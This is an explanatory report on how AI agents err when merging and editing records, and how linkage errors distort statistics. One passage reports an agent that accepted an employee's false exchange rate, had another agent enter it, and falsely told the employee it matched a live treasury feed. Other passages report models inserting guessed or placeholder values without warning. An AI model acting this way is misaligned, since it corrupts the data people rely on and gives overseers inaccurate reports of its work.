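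A hard veto is a fixed rule that overrides the match score. If both records have a value in a chosen field and the values are too different, the software sets the probability of a match to zero. A veto on tax numbers would keep the Okafor twins' records separate however high their match score. A veto on phone numbers would also separate two records of a restaurant that had changed its number, so vetoes work best on identifiers that rarely change.

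A sparsity-aware threshold requires a higher score to merge two records when they have fewer filled-in fields in common. Name is the only field filled in on both R3 and the other listings, so R3 would need a very high score to join either restaurant. A veto on mismatched phone numbers could not stop the merge, because R3 has no phone number.

Pavani and colleagues measured both safeguards by purity, the share of records that belong to the main entity in their cluster. On MusicBrainz, sparsity-aware thresholds raised purity from 77.7 to 86.1 percent, and vetoes raised it to 89.7 percent. On Restaurants, the thresholds added 1.5 points, and vetoes then raised purity from 53.1 to 84.4 percent. On three of the other datasets, adding vetoes lowered purity by 0.2 or 0.3 points, which may be noise because all these results come from single runs.

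Lauren and colleagues tested another alternative to transitive closure, grouping records by the pattern of links around each one. One of their best methods, Leiden, moves records between groups until links are dense within groups and sparse between them, so two dense groups joined by a single link usually stay separate. On 6.9 million South African HIV laboratory records, Leiden reduced the combined linkage error by 37 percent compared with transitive closure.

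Most of that gain came from finding more true matches. Recall rose by 2.5 points and precision by only 0.8, because transitive closure already had high precision in this test. Lauren and colleagues had used known answers to choose its best threshold. A strict enough threshold can therefore prevent a collapse, but it misses some true matches, and finding it requires labelled records.

### Records that arrive one at a time

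An agent usually works on a live database rather than clustering all the records at once. It attaches each new record to an existing cluster or starts a new one, so an early mistake becomes part of the evidence for later decisions.

*Incremental Record Linkage* (Gruenheid, Dong and Srivastava) gives the example of a Starbucks at 340 Mission Street in San Francisco, whose listing had the phone number of the branch at 123 Mission Street. The software put it in a cluster with that branch's three records. Later, two more records for 123 Mission Street arrived. The five correct records closely resembled each other, which made it clear that the sixth didn't belong. Software that only adds records to clusters would leave the mistake in place, but software that reconsiders old decisions could correct it.

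*Incremental Multi-source Entity Resolution for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Saeedi, Peukert and Rahm, 2020) uses data from three domains to test a way of repairing wrong merges. When new records arrive, the software regroups them together with the records in the existing clusters they link to. The results were as good as those from clustering everything from scratch, and they barely depended on the order in which records arrived. But the repair needs the original records, so a company that keeps only the merged "golden record" for each cluster can't regroup its members later.

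### The bar drops as the cluster grows

When an agent uses a language model as its matcher, the records already in a cluster can also affect how the model judges a new one. Han and colleagues tested this with suppliers to the French public sector, whose official company numbers show which records belong together. For each of the 266 companies with at least 17 records, they showed a model between one and 16 correct records and asked whether a new record belonged to the same company. The new record was either the company's own 17th record or one from a different company with a similar name.

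They kept the new record the same and changed only the number of records shown:

| Model | False matches, 1 shown | False matches, 16 shown | Recall, 1 shown | Recall, 16 shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8% | 25.0% | 22.6% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1% | 37.6% | 22.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4% | 33.8% | 42.5% | 81.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 4.1% | 17.7% | 14.3% | 44.4% |
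| Mistral-24B | 0.4% | 24.1% | 2.6% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5% | 24.5% | 11% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0% | 22.0% | 0% | 53% |

The false match rate here is the share of similarly named outsiders that the model accepted. It rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in the six open-weight models, and by 24.0 and 22.0 points in the two Claude models, which were tested on a smaller version with 100 companies. Han and colleagues call this effect "profile accretion".

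Recall rose too, so the extra records might have helped the models recognise the company. To check, Han and colleagues calculated the open models' AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen true member above a randomly chosen outsider. It rose only from about 0.7 to between 0.75 and 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The models had become slightly better at telling companies apart and much more likely to accept a candidate as a match. When a stricter threshold brought false matches back to their original rate, only Qwen3-32B clearly found more true members than it had with a single record.

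Models make more false matches as a group of records grows, probably because each additional record adds another city or version of the name that an outsider might share. Three models accepted outsiders that they had rejected when comparing them with each of the 16 members separately. The longer prompt doesn't explain the increase, because showing the same record 16 times lowered the false match rate in five of the six open models.

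An agent that sends only uncertain cases to a person would miss many of these errors. In a test where clusters grew as records arrived, 90 percent of Qwen2.5-32B's decisions about clusters of eight or more records had a stated probability of at least 99.99 percent, as did 83 percent of its wrong decisions.

### One intruder brings in others

Han and colleagues tested what happens after a false merge. They took a cluster of four correct records and replaced one with a record from another company. Then they asked models whether a second record from that other company belonged to the cluster. Qwen2.5-32B accepted the second record 30.8 percent of the time when the cluster was clean and 55.1 percent when it contained the wrong record. All six open models accepted more of these records after the swap.

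The Claude results are less certain. Acceptance rose from 7.5 to 14.2 percent in Haiku 5.5 and from 11.3 to 17.0 percent in Sonnet 5, though the Sonnet 5 increase could be chance. With reasoning switched on, acceptance in Sonnet 5 rose more clearly, from 13.2 to 24.5 percent.

The models were right in one sense, because the second record did match a record in the cluster. A perfect pairwise matcher with transitive closure would also add every other record of the intruder's company, so a false merge keeps growing even if the matcher makes no further mistakes. For example, after the bank merges the Okafor twins, a letter from either address will correctly match something in their joint record.

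### Where the effect disappears, and what helps

Profile accretion did not appear in a second dataset, of Czech and Bulgarian suppliers with full addresses. A single record was usually enough to identify a company in that dataset, with recall of 77 to 99 percent. Going from one record to 16 changed false matches by between -9.3 and +2.0 points. Adding street addresses to the French records did not remove profile accretion there, so a longer record does not always identify a company better. The intruder effect still appeared in 11 of 12 tests on the Czech and Bulgarian data. In one of these, Qwen2.5-32B's acceptance rate rose from 2.4 to 67.5 percent.

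The results also depend on how the models are asked. When Han and colleagues asked them to sort a whole set of records into groups, false matches mostly fell as the set grew, but so did recall. The French test concentrated on the hardest cases, since the outsiders had similar names and 88 percent of the companies in the full data had only one record. Its false match rates are therefore much higher than a typical database would produce, though the companies with 17 or more records had won nearly 10 percent of the contract lots.

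Telling the model to be sceptical reduced false matches in some models and increased them in others. Showing only the cluster's four most recent members helped little, because most of the rise in false matches happens by the fourth record. Setting one stricter threshold using labelled data worked. Han and colleagues chose the threshold to match the precision of a system that compares each new record only with the first member of a cluster. Five of the six models then found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches as that system, with no detectable loss of precision.

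Separate thresholds for each cluster size did no better, and neither did cluster audits. In an audit, the model compared existing members with the first one again and removed those it rejected. This increased model calls per record from 2.37 to 3.00 and left F1 unchanged. Keeping wrong records out of clusters from the start took fewer model calls and was at least as effective.

Setting such a threshold requires a fine-grained score as well as labelled records. Han and colleagues could not get token probabilities from the Claude models, so they had to ask each question three times instead. Some of Qwen2.5-32B's probabilities were so high that they rounded to 1, so the threshold had to use log-odds instead.

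### Finding clusters that have gone wrong

The structure of a cluster can show where to look for false merges. Splink's *Graph metrics* defines a bridge as a link whose removal would split a cluster in two, and warns that a bridge between two well-connected groups may be a false match. It also advises checking whether the largest clusters are plausible, since what looks like one person with more than 100 records may be several people.

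*TransClean* (De Meer Pardo and Braschler, 2025) runs the matcher on the pairs that transitive closure joined without comparing them. If the matcher rejects many of these pairs, the cluster probably contains a false link. For the sushi listings, this check would compare Portland with Seattle and find the contradiction without labelled data. The full method also has people label a limited number of pairs. On datasets with several sources, it raised F1 by an average of 24 points over ordinary pairwise matching.

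These checks can't find a false merge of two records. The only link between the two is always a bridge, and there is no uncompared pair to test. *Identifying “problematic” clusters in record linkage using graph measures* (Stone, 2024) therefore defines a problematic cluster as one with at least three records. If each Okafor twin has a single record at the bank, their merged cluster will look the same as a correct pair to these checks.

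### Why early error rates are too low

Auditors often check a new agent soon after launch, when many clusters are still small. Suppose an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 makes 1,000 decisions about new records, half of which belong to the cluster while the other half come from similarly named companies. At the rates that Han and colleagues measured, the results would be:

| Records already in each cluster | Correct merges | False merges | Share of merges that are wrong |
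|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 2 or 3 | 4% |
| 16 | 355 | about 122 | 26% |

The 4 percent is rough because the even split is invented and the rate for clusters of one record comes from a single false match in 200 tries. But the same model with the same instructions would make about 50 times as many false merges once the clusters had grown. A larger database would also create more chances for false links, and existing false merges would attract more records.

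If most customers have only one or two records, the overall average error rate may barely change while the most active customers' clusters fill with other people's records. Auditors should therefore log the size of each cluster when the agent adds to it, report error rates separately for small and large clusters, and measure those rates again as the clusters grow.

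## How AI models corrupt the contents of records they edit

An agent can match records correctly and still damage them while editing. An agent told to put all birth dates into one format may also change a digit in a phone number, drop a sentence from a complaint, or fill an empty field with a guess.

### Testing an edit by reversing it

In April 2026, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville published a broad test of this kind of damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments covering 52 kinds of document, from accounting ledgers and database schemas to recipes and music notation. Each environment is built around a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

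To grade an edit, someone normally has to prepare the correct result first. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse. One edit might be to split a ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and its inverse would be to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. The model does the merge in a new session, without seeing the original. If it makes no mistakes in either step, the merged ledger matches the original. Any difference, such as a $1,480 hotel bill that has become $1,840 or disappeared, means the model made a mistake.

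Each kind of document has its own program, which compares the two versions and scores their agreement from 0 to 100, ignoring trivial differences such as extra spaces. The main test chains ten round trips, each counted as two interactions, so the model keeps working on a document that contains its earlier mistakes.

The method can't show whether the edit or its inverse caused a loss. It also gives higher scores to a model that does only part of an edit, because there is less to reverse. An AI model classified 16.7 percent of about 12,400 steps as partial attempts, so the scores may be slightly too high. Only 3 percent of the steps left the document unchanged or produced empty or unrelated output, so the low scores mostly come from failed attempts to follow the instructions.

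### A few large failures

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, all from March 2026 or earlier. These are the scores of seven of them after 20 interactions, with the share of runs in which at least one round trip cost 10 points or more:

| Model | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with a large failure | Share of loss from large failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9 | 38.1% | 86.3% |
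| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1 | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 60.7% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 68.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 79.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.7 | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. Nearly all of the loss came from large failures rather than small slips. The models reproduced the document almost perfectly in many round trips, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Better models had fewer of these failures and had them later.

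The tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are 16 months apart and scored 14.7 and 71.5, respectively. Newer models probably do better, so the pattern of failures is likely to stay relevant longer than the scores.

### Missing entries and wrong entries

A model can lose content by deleting it or by corrupting what remains. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting entries. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 96 and scores 80 out of 100, they attribute 4 of the 20 lost points to deletion and 16 to corruption. This method works for 38 of the 52 kinds of document, though it can miss a deletion if the model also duplicates or invents an entry.

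By this measure, deletion caused 70 to 73 percent of the loss in two weak models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rest of the loss came from content that was still there but wrong. The gap was smaller in a second analysis, which labelled individual failures instead of counting lost points. Deletions made up 43 percent of GPT-4o's failures and 28 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's.

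Better models make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors are silent, so some of the progress helps people overseeing agents less than it seems to. Someone who compares the number of rows before and after a job will notice a missing record, but not a wrong phone number, which leaves the row count unchanged and usually has the right number of digits.

### Longer documents, irrelevant files and tools

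Laban and colleagues tested the effect of length with GPT-5.4 on five kinds of document that consist mostly of lists, including ledgers and spreadsheets. They cut each document to several lengths and used the same edits for all of them:

| Document length | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

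The gap between the shortest and longest documents grew from about 7 points to more than 31. Even the longest were tiny by database standards, since 10,000 tokens would hold only 200 customers at 50 tokens per customer.

Irrelevant files had a similar delayed effect. In the main test, each environment included one to five "distractors", documents on a related topic that the model didn't need. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after the first round trip and by 6.3 points after the tenth, from 71.5 to 77.8. A short trial would understate the harm from both long documents and irrelevant files.

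In the main test, the models wrote out new versions of the files themselves. Laban and colleagues also tested four models with a basic harness, software that let them read, write and delete files and run Python programs. All four scored lower with the harness than without it. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 rather than 71.5, and GPT-4.1 scored 40.4 rather than 49.5.

This is weak evidence against tools in general, because the harness had no command for replacing one passage without changing the rest of the file. A model could write a Python program to do that, but it could also read the whole file and rewrite it, with the same risks as before.

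### Why checking a few edits gives false comfort

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a large failure in 38.1 percent of its runs, each of which had ten round trips. If every round trip carries the same risk, that risk is about 4.7 percent. A manager who checked five random round trips would see no large failure about 79 percent of the time, and might conclude that the model was safe to leave unsupervised.

A short trial is also a poor way to choose between models. After one round trip, 13.9 percent of GPT-5.4 runs and 14.9 percent of GPT-5 runs had contained a large failure. After ten round trips, the figures were 55.2 and 71.5 percent.

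The problem can be much worse in a database. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 edits to a database of 100,000 records, and 20 of the edits are bad. If each bad edit damages a different set of 300 records, 6,000 records end up wrong. Someone who checks 50 random edits has a 90 percent chance of finding no errors. If the 6,000 errors came from 6,000 separate edits, checking five random edits would reveal at least one error 99 percent of the time.

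Checking 50 random records would find at least one damaged record about 95 percent of the time, regardless of how the errors arose. But the checker would need an older copy or an outside source to compare the records with, because a corrupted record can look normal.

Another AI model cannot reliably replace that comparison. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well edited documents preserved the originals. Its ratings explained about 40 percent of the variance in the researchers' own scores, measured by rank. That fell to 22 percent when the two versions were similar in length, so that missing text no longer revealed the damage. AI judges tended to give damaged documents high scores because the documents still looked much like the originals.

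### How errors compound

Suppose a clean-up job runs over a whole database and leaves any given record undamaged with a probability of 99.9 percent. If errors are independent, the share of records still intact after n passes is 0.999ⁿ:

| Fidelity per pass | Intact after 10 passes | Intact after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% |

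A job that runs every night reaches 100 passes in a little over three months. At 99.9 percent fidelity, almost one record in ten would then contain an error that the job introduced.

Large failures make the result less predictable, even if the average stays the same. Suppose each pass has a 1 percent chance of damaging a random tenth of the records and otherwise does no harm. The expected share intact after 100 passes is still about 90 percent. But about 37 percent of databases would have no damage, while others would have 10, 19 or 27 percent of their records damaged after one, two or three failures. A company that had no failures in its first 50 passes would have learned little about how many records a failure would damage.

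In DELEGATE-52, scores fell more slowly than they would have if every round trip had lost the same proportion. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 after one round trip. At that rate of loss it would have scored 56 after ten, but it scored 71.5. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 50 round trips, the same rate would have left a score of about 5. GPT-5.4 scored 58.7, and its score was still falling at the end.

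Part of the reason is that the same edits were repeated. In a separate comparison, Laban and colleagues had a model either repeat one edit and its inverse ten times or work through several different edits. GPT-5.4's final score was 87.1 with the repeated edit and 66.9 with the varied ones. An agent that reformats the same column every night is closer to the repeated case, while one that gets a new clean-up request each week is closer to the varied one.

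The documents also differ in how easily they are corrupted. The most vulnerable ones lose much of their content early, and the average then falls more slowly because the rest lose less. The same would happen in a database where a tenth of the records have a 1 percent risk of corruption on each pass and the rest have none. The average risk starts at 0.1 percent, as before, but 93.7 percent of the records remain intact after 100 passes instead of 90.5 percent. Later errors may also fall on entries that are already wrong, which lowers the score only slightly.

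Errors can also compound faster than independence predicts when each edit depends on the ones before. *NetlistBench* (2026), published in August, tests edits to text descriptions of electronic circuits. Each instruction chains several edits that depend on one another, and all of them have to be right. If the edits were independent, the success rate for 15 edits would be the rate for three, raised to the fifth power:

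| Model | 3 edits | 15 edits, predicted | 15 edits, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 18% | 34% |
| Gemini | 70% | 17% | 6% |

Claude and Gemini did worse than predicted and GPT-4.1 did better, so the simple formula can underestimate or overestimate the damage. A company can't reliably calculate the damage after 100 passes from the damage after one, so it needs to measure the damage after many passes.

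### From documents to databases

Most edits in DELEGATE-52 reorganised much of a document, and in the main test the model wrote out the edited files in full, so each edit put every entry at risk. A database agent can instead send a command to set one customer's postcode, and the database changes only that field. Because the model doesn't have to copy the other fields, the DELEGATE-52 results don't show that an agent will corrupt a quarter of a customer database.

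DELEGATE-52 is closer to what happens when an agent exports a table, rewrites the file and imports it again. It is also relevant when an agent rewrites a long free-text field, such as a patient's case notes. A short command can still do great damage if it selects the wrong records. If an agent tries to correct the postcodes of one street but writes a condition that covers the whole city, it will change thousands of records in one step, and a few checks miss this kind of rare, large failure.

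Business records with a regular layout are also at risk. Models generally did better on repetitive, densely structured documents and worse on ordinary prose, but these effects were small. After a single round trip, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3 on science and engineering files and 95.6 on code and configuration files, but only 91.5 on structured records, which include accounting ledgers. This may be because a programming language limits what can come next, while the rest of a customer's record doesn't determine the last digit of her phone number.

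On 15 May 2026, Laban, Schnabel and Neville responded to some of the reactions to the paper in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test, not a measure of overall capability or of whether users get what they need. Strong models lost 19 to 34 percent over 20 interactions, but less than 1 percent on Python files. They also caution that the basic harness does not represent commercial products, which can limit the damage with verification steps and specialised tools.

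That is a fair objection to treating the 25 percent as a forecast. But Microsoft only explains why the damage might be smaller in a product with those safeguards, and gives no scores to show how much smaller. A buyer could measure the damage from a particular product by running reversible edits on a copy of the buyer's own data.

### What newer tests add

Several tests published since April suggest that narrower edits prevent some of the damage. *PatchWrite* (August 2026) studied AI systems that repair faults in scientific manuscripts. Replacing a whole section damaged a line that had been correct, while replacing only the faulty line preserved the rest. The typesetting software accepted every file under both methods, so checking that a file compiled could not reveal the damage.

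*ECHO* (June 2026) takes a similar approach to presentations. The model issues small commands, and ordinary software carries them out and keeps snapshots. In the largest test, the software restored the original file exactly after 445 commands. Mistakes can therefore be undone, but somebody still has to notice them.

High average scores can also hide failed edits in newer systems. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a September test of edits to office files, gives each result both a score and a strict pass or fail, which is the relevant measure for a customer's bank details. On each of the first four easy tasks, the agent Codex scored 90 out of 100 but failed the strict check.

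Precise tools don't help when the agent writes the wrong value to the right field. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (September 2026) describes a finance employee who falsely claims that the approved dollar-to-euro rate has moved from 0.92 to 0.88. According to the company's records, the approved rate is 0.92 and only an outside treasury feed could show a later change.

GPT-5.6-Sol told a second agent to enter 0.88 anyway. The second agent made the change and validated the file. GPT-5.6-Sol then confirmed that nothing else had changed and told the employee that the rate now matched the "live Treasury snapshot". Every check passed, but the company was left with a wrong exchange rate. The paper classifies 35 percent of GPT-5.6-Sol's runs as "confessed destructive correction", the category this case illustrates. The test was designed around false accusations, so the rate is probably much lower in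 everyday work, but users of real databases also make confident, mistaken requests.

More checking by the agent may not solve this. Toloka, which sells data and testing services for AI, reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 checked records more often "and still does not leave it alone". Toloka also warned that reading a record back does not prove that the model judged it correctly.

### Guessed values

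Filling in missing values carries a separate risk, because the record has no correct value to preserve. An agent can leave every existing value unchanged and still add thousands of false ones. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) found that database commands written by AI models sometimes contained placeholder values, with no warning to the user.

Models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026)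 gave rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates are not the share of all answers that are wrong, which also depends on how much a model knows. Suppose an agent has to fill 1,000 empty fields and knows the right value for 600 of them:

| Model | Rate, and date of test | Wrong values entered | Fields left empty | Share of entered values that are wrong |
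|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% (November 2026) | 236 | 164 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% (October 2026) | 200 | 200 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% (October 2026) | 44 | 356 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% (October 2026) | 16 | 384 | 3% |

The 600 is invented, and the real number would differ between models. The test also covers general facts, while an agent may be able to look a value up or work it out from other fields. For example, a full postcode usually determines the city. But no model can work out a customer's birth date from her name and address, and a model that often guesses is dangerous in such a field, however many facts it has learned. A company that rewards an agent for filling more fields will favour the model that guesses most.

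A value can be true but still wrong for the record. In Steiner and Bizer's experiment, for example, GPT-5.2 supplied current revenues for older company data.

Guesses can also cause false merges. In the earlier calculation, the chance that both Okafor records belonged to one man was 48 percent if one of them had no postcode. Suppose an agent fills the gap by copying the postcode from the most similar record in the database, which is the other twin's. The postcodes now agree, and the calculated probability rises to 99.9 percent. The matcher then merges the twins' records without sending the pair to a reviewer.

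## What wrong records do to the statistics and decisions built on them

Suppose the bank's agent has merged the Okafor twins' records. Each twin owes $12,000, and the bank never lends one customer more than $20,000. The joint record shows a debt of $24,000, so the loan system refuses both men further credit. The monthly report also counts one customer too few. One such error hardly matters, but 2,000 such merges among 100,000 customers would raise the average deposit per customer by 2 percent with no change in total deposits. The bank's analysts also use the customer table to train a model that predicts who will default, and the merged record lists one twin's salary with both twins' debts.

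### Why fixing the source leaves the copies wrong

If someone finds the mistake and separates the records, that corrects the bank's main database, but a marketing platform that imported the customer list once, in March, still has a single record for both Okafor twins. Systems that update every night receive the corrected record and a new one for the second twin. But there, as in the main database, someone still has to work out which twin each entry added while the records were merged belongs to.

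Some copies don't contain an individual record to correct. A total in a report to the regulator has no Okafor row, so somebody has to recalculate it. Correcting the customer table also doesn't change a model already trained on it, so the analysts have to retrain the model.

The error can also come back after it is corrected. If an agent later fills a gap in the main database from the marketing platform, it may copy the wrong twin's phone number into the repaired record. The two systems will then agree, which looks like independent confirmation. To prevent this, the bank needs a list of every system that received the merged record and has to send each one a correction.

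### How false links flatten a trend

False merges and false links between files also distort statistics, even when nobody looks at individual records. Suppose an analyst links incomes in one file to spending in another, and people really spend $300 more for every extra $1,000 they earn. The true slope from regressing spending on income is then 0.3, which equals the covariance of the two divided by the variance of income.

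In 1965, Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan worked out what happens to the slope if a share λ of the links is wrong at random. Among the correct links, income and spending have their true covariance. A wrong link pairs one person's income with a random stranger's spending, so the covariance among the wrong links is zero. The incomes themselves haven't changed, and neither has their variance. The slope in the linked data is therefore

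(1 − λ) × true slope + λ × 0 = (1 − λ) × true slope.

If 16 percent of the links are wrong, the analyst will find that people spend only $252 more per $1,000, instead of $300. An analyst who knows the share of wrong links, λ, can recover the $300 by dividing the estimate by 1 − λ. (In a file of n records the exact factor is 1 − λ − λ/(n − 1), but the last term is negligible in a large file.)

Scheuren and Winkler (1993), in *Regression Analysis of Data Files that Are Computer Matched*, agreed that even moderate matching errors could severely bias a slope. But they doubted the assumption that a record is equally likely to be mismatched with every other record. Software that compares names and addresses mostly confuses people with similar names and addresses, who may well have similar incomes. Suppose the true slope is $300 and 84% of the links are correct. If the slope among the false links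 is $100 instead of zero, the linked data will give $268, and dividing by 0.84 to correct for the false links will give $319, which is too high.

Lahiri and Larsen's *Regression Analysis with Linked Data* (2005) gives a correction that doesn't need this assumption. It uses a separate probability for each person a record might belong to. Suppose a spending record has a 90 percent chance of belonging to a woman who earns $30,000 and a 10 percent chance of belonging to one who earns $70,000. The expected income behind that spending is 0.9 × $30,000 + 0.1 × $70,000, or $34,000. If the analyst replaces every linked income with the expected income, the regression gives the right slope on average.

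The probabilities have to be right, though, and matching software can badly underestimate how many of its links are false. *FlexRL* (Robach, van de Wiel and Hof, 2026) linked two waves of a household survey in Emilia-Romagna, Italy. The waves had 1,479 and 1,524 participants, 898 of whom took part in both, and the survey's own identifiers showed which links were correct. The software's probabilities implied that 2 percent of the links were false, but the true figure was 16 percent. An analyst who found a slope of $252 and corrected it for 2 percent false links would get $257, hardly better than no correction.

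Robach and colleagues expected the software's estimate to be biased because its model treats sex and occupation as independent, and in this survey they aren't. They also tried adding invented people to one of the files. Any link to an invented person must be false, so they used the number of such links to estimate how many links among the real people were false. The estimate was 10 percent, which is closer but still too low.

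### Counting a population from two lists

Statistics offices use linked lists to estimate how many people both lists missed. If n1 people are on the first list, n2 on the second and m on both, the estimated population is

N = n1 × n2 / m.

This works because, if the second list covers 80 percent of the population, it should also cover about 80 percent of the people on the first list. In a town of 10,000 people, lists of 9,000 and 8,000 should have 7,200 people in common, and 9,000 × 8,000 / 7,200 gives 10,000.

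Suppose the software misses 5 percent of the true matches. It finds only 6,840 of the 7,200 people on both lists, so the estimate rises from 10,000 to 10,526, an overcount of 5.3 percent (1/0.95 = 1.053). False links lower the estimate. If the software also wrongly linked 360 people, the two errors would cancel, although 5 percent of the links would be false.

*Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) tested a correction for these errors. Staff carefully match a random sample of the first list again, count the missed and false links, and scale both counts up to the whole list. They add the missed links to m and subtract the false ones. In simulations with 5 percent of matches missed and few false links, the uncorrected estimate was 4.5 percent too high, while the corrected one was almost exactly right on average.

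However, the correction makes individual estimates less precise, because the sample might contain unusually many or few errors. In one of Račinskij's scenarios, missed and false links nearly cancelled, so the uncorrected estimate was only 0.24 percent too high on average and typically closer to the truth than the corrected one. But a statistics office can't know that its errors cancel without checking a sample, and the errors may stop cancelling when an agent gets a new matching rule.

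Even a very good linkage leaves many people unlinked. According to *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources*, statisticians matched 95.75 percent of the people in the 2021 Census of England and Wales to the NHS's register of patients, leaving about 2.4 million unmatched. Some of them may be missing from the register, but if all of them were missed matches, a population estimate based on these two lists would be 4.4 percent too high.

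### Why a name change can hide a match

The matching weights from the first section help explain why errors affect some people more than others. Suppose a woman has two records with the same surname, birth date and postcode. With that section's values and one true match per million pairs, the probability that the two records belong to the same person is 99.9 percent. If she marries and changes her surname between records, the surname's weight drops from +6.57 to −4.31 and the probability falls to 28 percent. If she also moves to a new postcode, it falls to about 0.01 percent.

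The problem is that the calculation uses the same m, 0.95, for everybody. *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (2025) reports that about 80 percent of women adopt their spouse's surname. If the bank knew that a customer had just married and set m for her surname to 0.2, the probability after the name change would be 86 percent instead of 28 percent, as long as she hadn't moved.

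A surname change can also mislead an agent that fills in missing fields. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) tested software that guesses a voter's race from her surname. The paper looked at North Carolina women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. The software classified 10.9 percent of the Hispanic women correctly by their current surname and 50.6 percent by their previous one. For the Asian women, the figures were 13.5 and 40.1 percent.

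### How uneven errors distort comparisons

Suppose that 10 percent of patients in group A return to hospital within a year, and 12 percent in group B. The software recognises a returning patient by linking the two visits, and it misses 5 percent of these links in group A and 20 percent in group B. The hospital's report will then show return rates of 9.5 and 9.6 percent. Group B's true rate is one-fifth higher, but the report shows almost no difference. A larger sample would not fix this, because the error is systematic.

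Missed matches lower measured readmission rates in practice. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data* applied the English health service's linkage rules to intensive care records of children whose true identities were known from a separate patient number. The rules missed 4.1 percent of matches and made false matches at a rate of 0.2 percent, and the measured readmission rate was 3.8 percent too low. Errors affected ethnic minority patients more than others.

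Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-based name embeddings reduce ethnic disparities in record linkage quality*, tested how large such gaps could become. They took 848,566 North Carolina voter records, added errors modelled on real changes in voters' names, and linked the damaged records back to the originals. In the harshest version, they damaged about 1 percent of names among white voters but far more among minorities, including over two-thirds of surnames among Indigenous and Pacific Islander voters. They compared a standard method, which compares spelling and gives rare names more weight, with a new one that groups first names by features such as length and number of parts:

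| | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Missed matches, white voters | 15.3% | 18.1% |
| Missed matches, Black voters | 23.9% | 18.7% |
| Missed matches, Asian voters | 46.1% | 21.9% |
| Missed matches, Hispanic voters | 51.5% | 28.3% |
| Missed matches, Indigenous and Pacific Islander voters | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| False matches, all voters | 0.55% | 4.28% |

The researchers decided how many errors each group got, so these figures don't estimate how often real voters go unmatched. When every group had the same share of damaged names, the gaps were comparatively small, which suggests that better data entry would help more than cleverer name comparison. The new method narrowed the gaps a great deal but made nearly eight times as many false matches. That would make it a poor choice wherever merging two people's records does much more harm than failing to link records that belong to the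 same person.

The evidence from real databases is more mixed. For *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had people check 62,000 pairs of health records from four Indiana sources. F1 ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across racial groups, but much of this variation was between databases. For example, matching was worse in newborn screening records than in the state's main health network for white, Black and Asian patients alike.

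The study probably understates the problem, though. Barboi and colleagues assigned a pair to a racial or ethnic group only if both records listed the same group, and 84 percent of records in the main network listed no ethnicity. These comparisons therefore left out pairs with missing or conflicting entries, where accuracy varied most. An older review, *Data Linkage*, found lower linkage rates for minorities in seven of 14 studies and no difference in five. In one Australian study, mothers born in Australia had the lower linkage rate because more of them used private hospitals that didn't record full names.

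A low linkage rate doesn't always mean the software missed matches. In *Linking migration and hospital data in England*, Burns, Wyke and colleagues linked 1.8 million records of migrants and refugees to the health service's patient register and then to hospital records. They found 63 percent in the register and 25 percent in the hospital data. People on work and student visas were less likely to appear in the hospital data than refugees, but they may simply have gone to hospital less, or never have come to England. The evidence that names affected linkage was clearer. About a quarter of the refugees found in the register were matched only after the software allowed additional first names, compared with under 3 percent of people on other visas.

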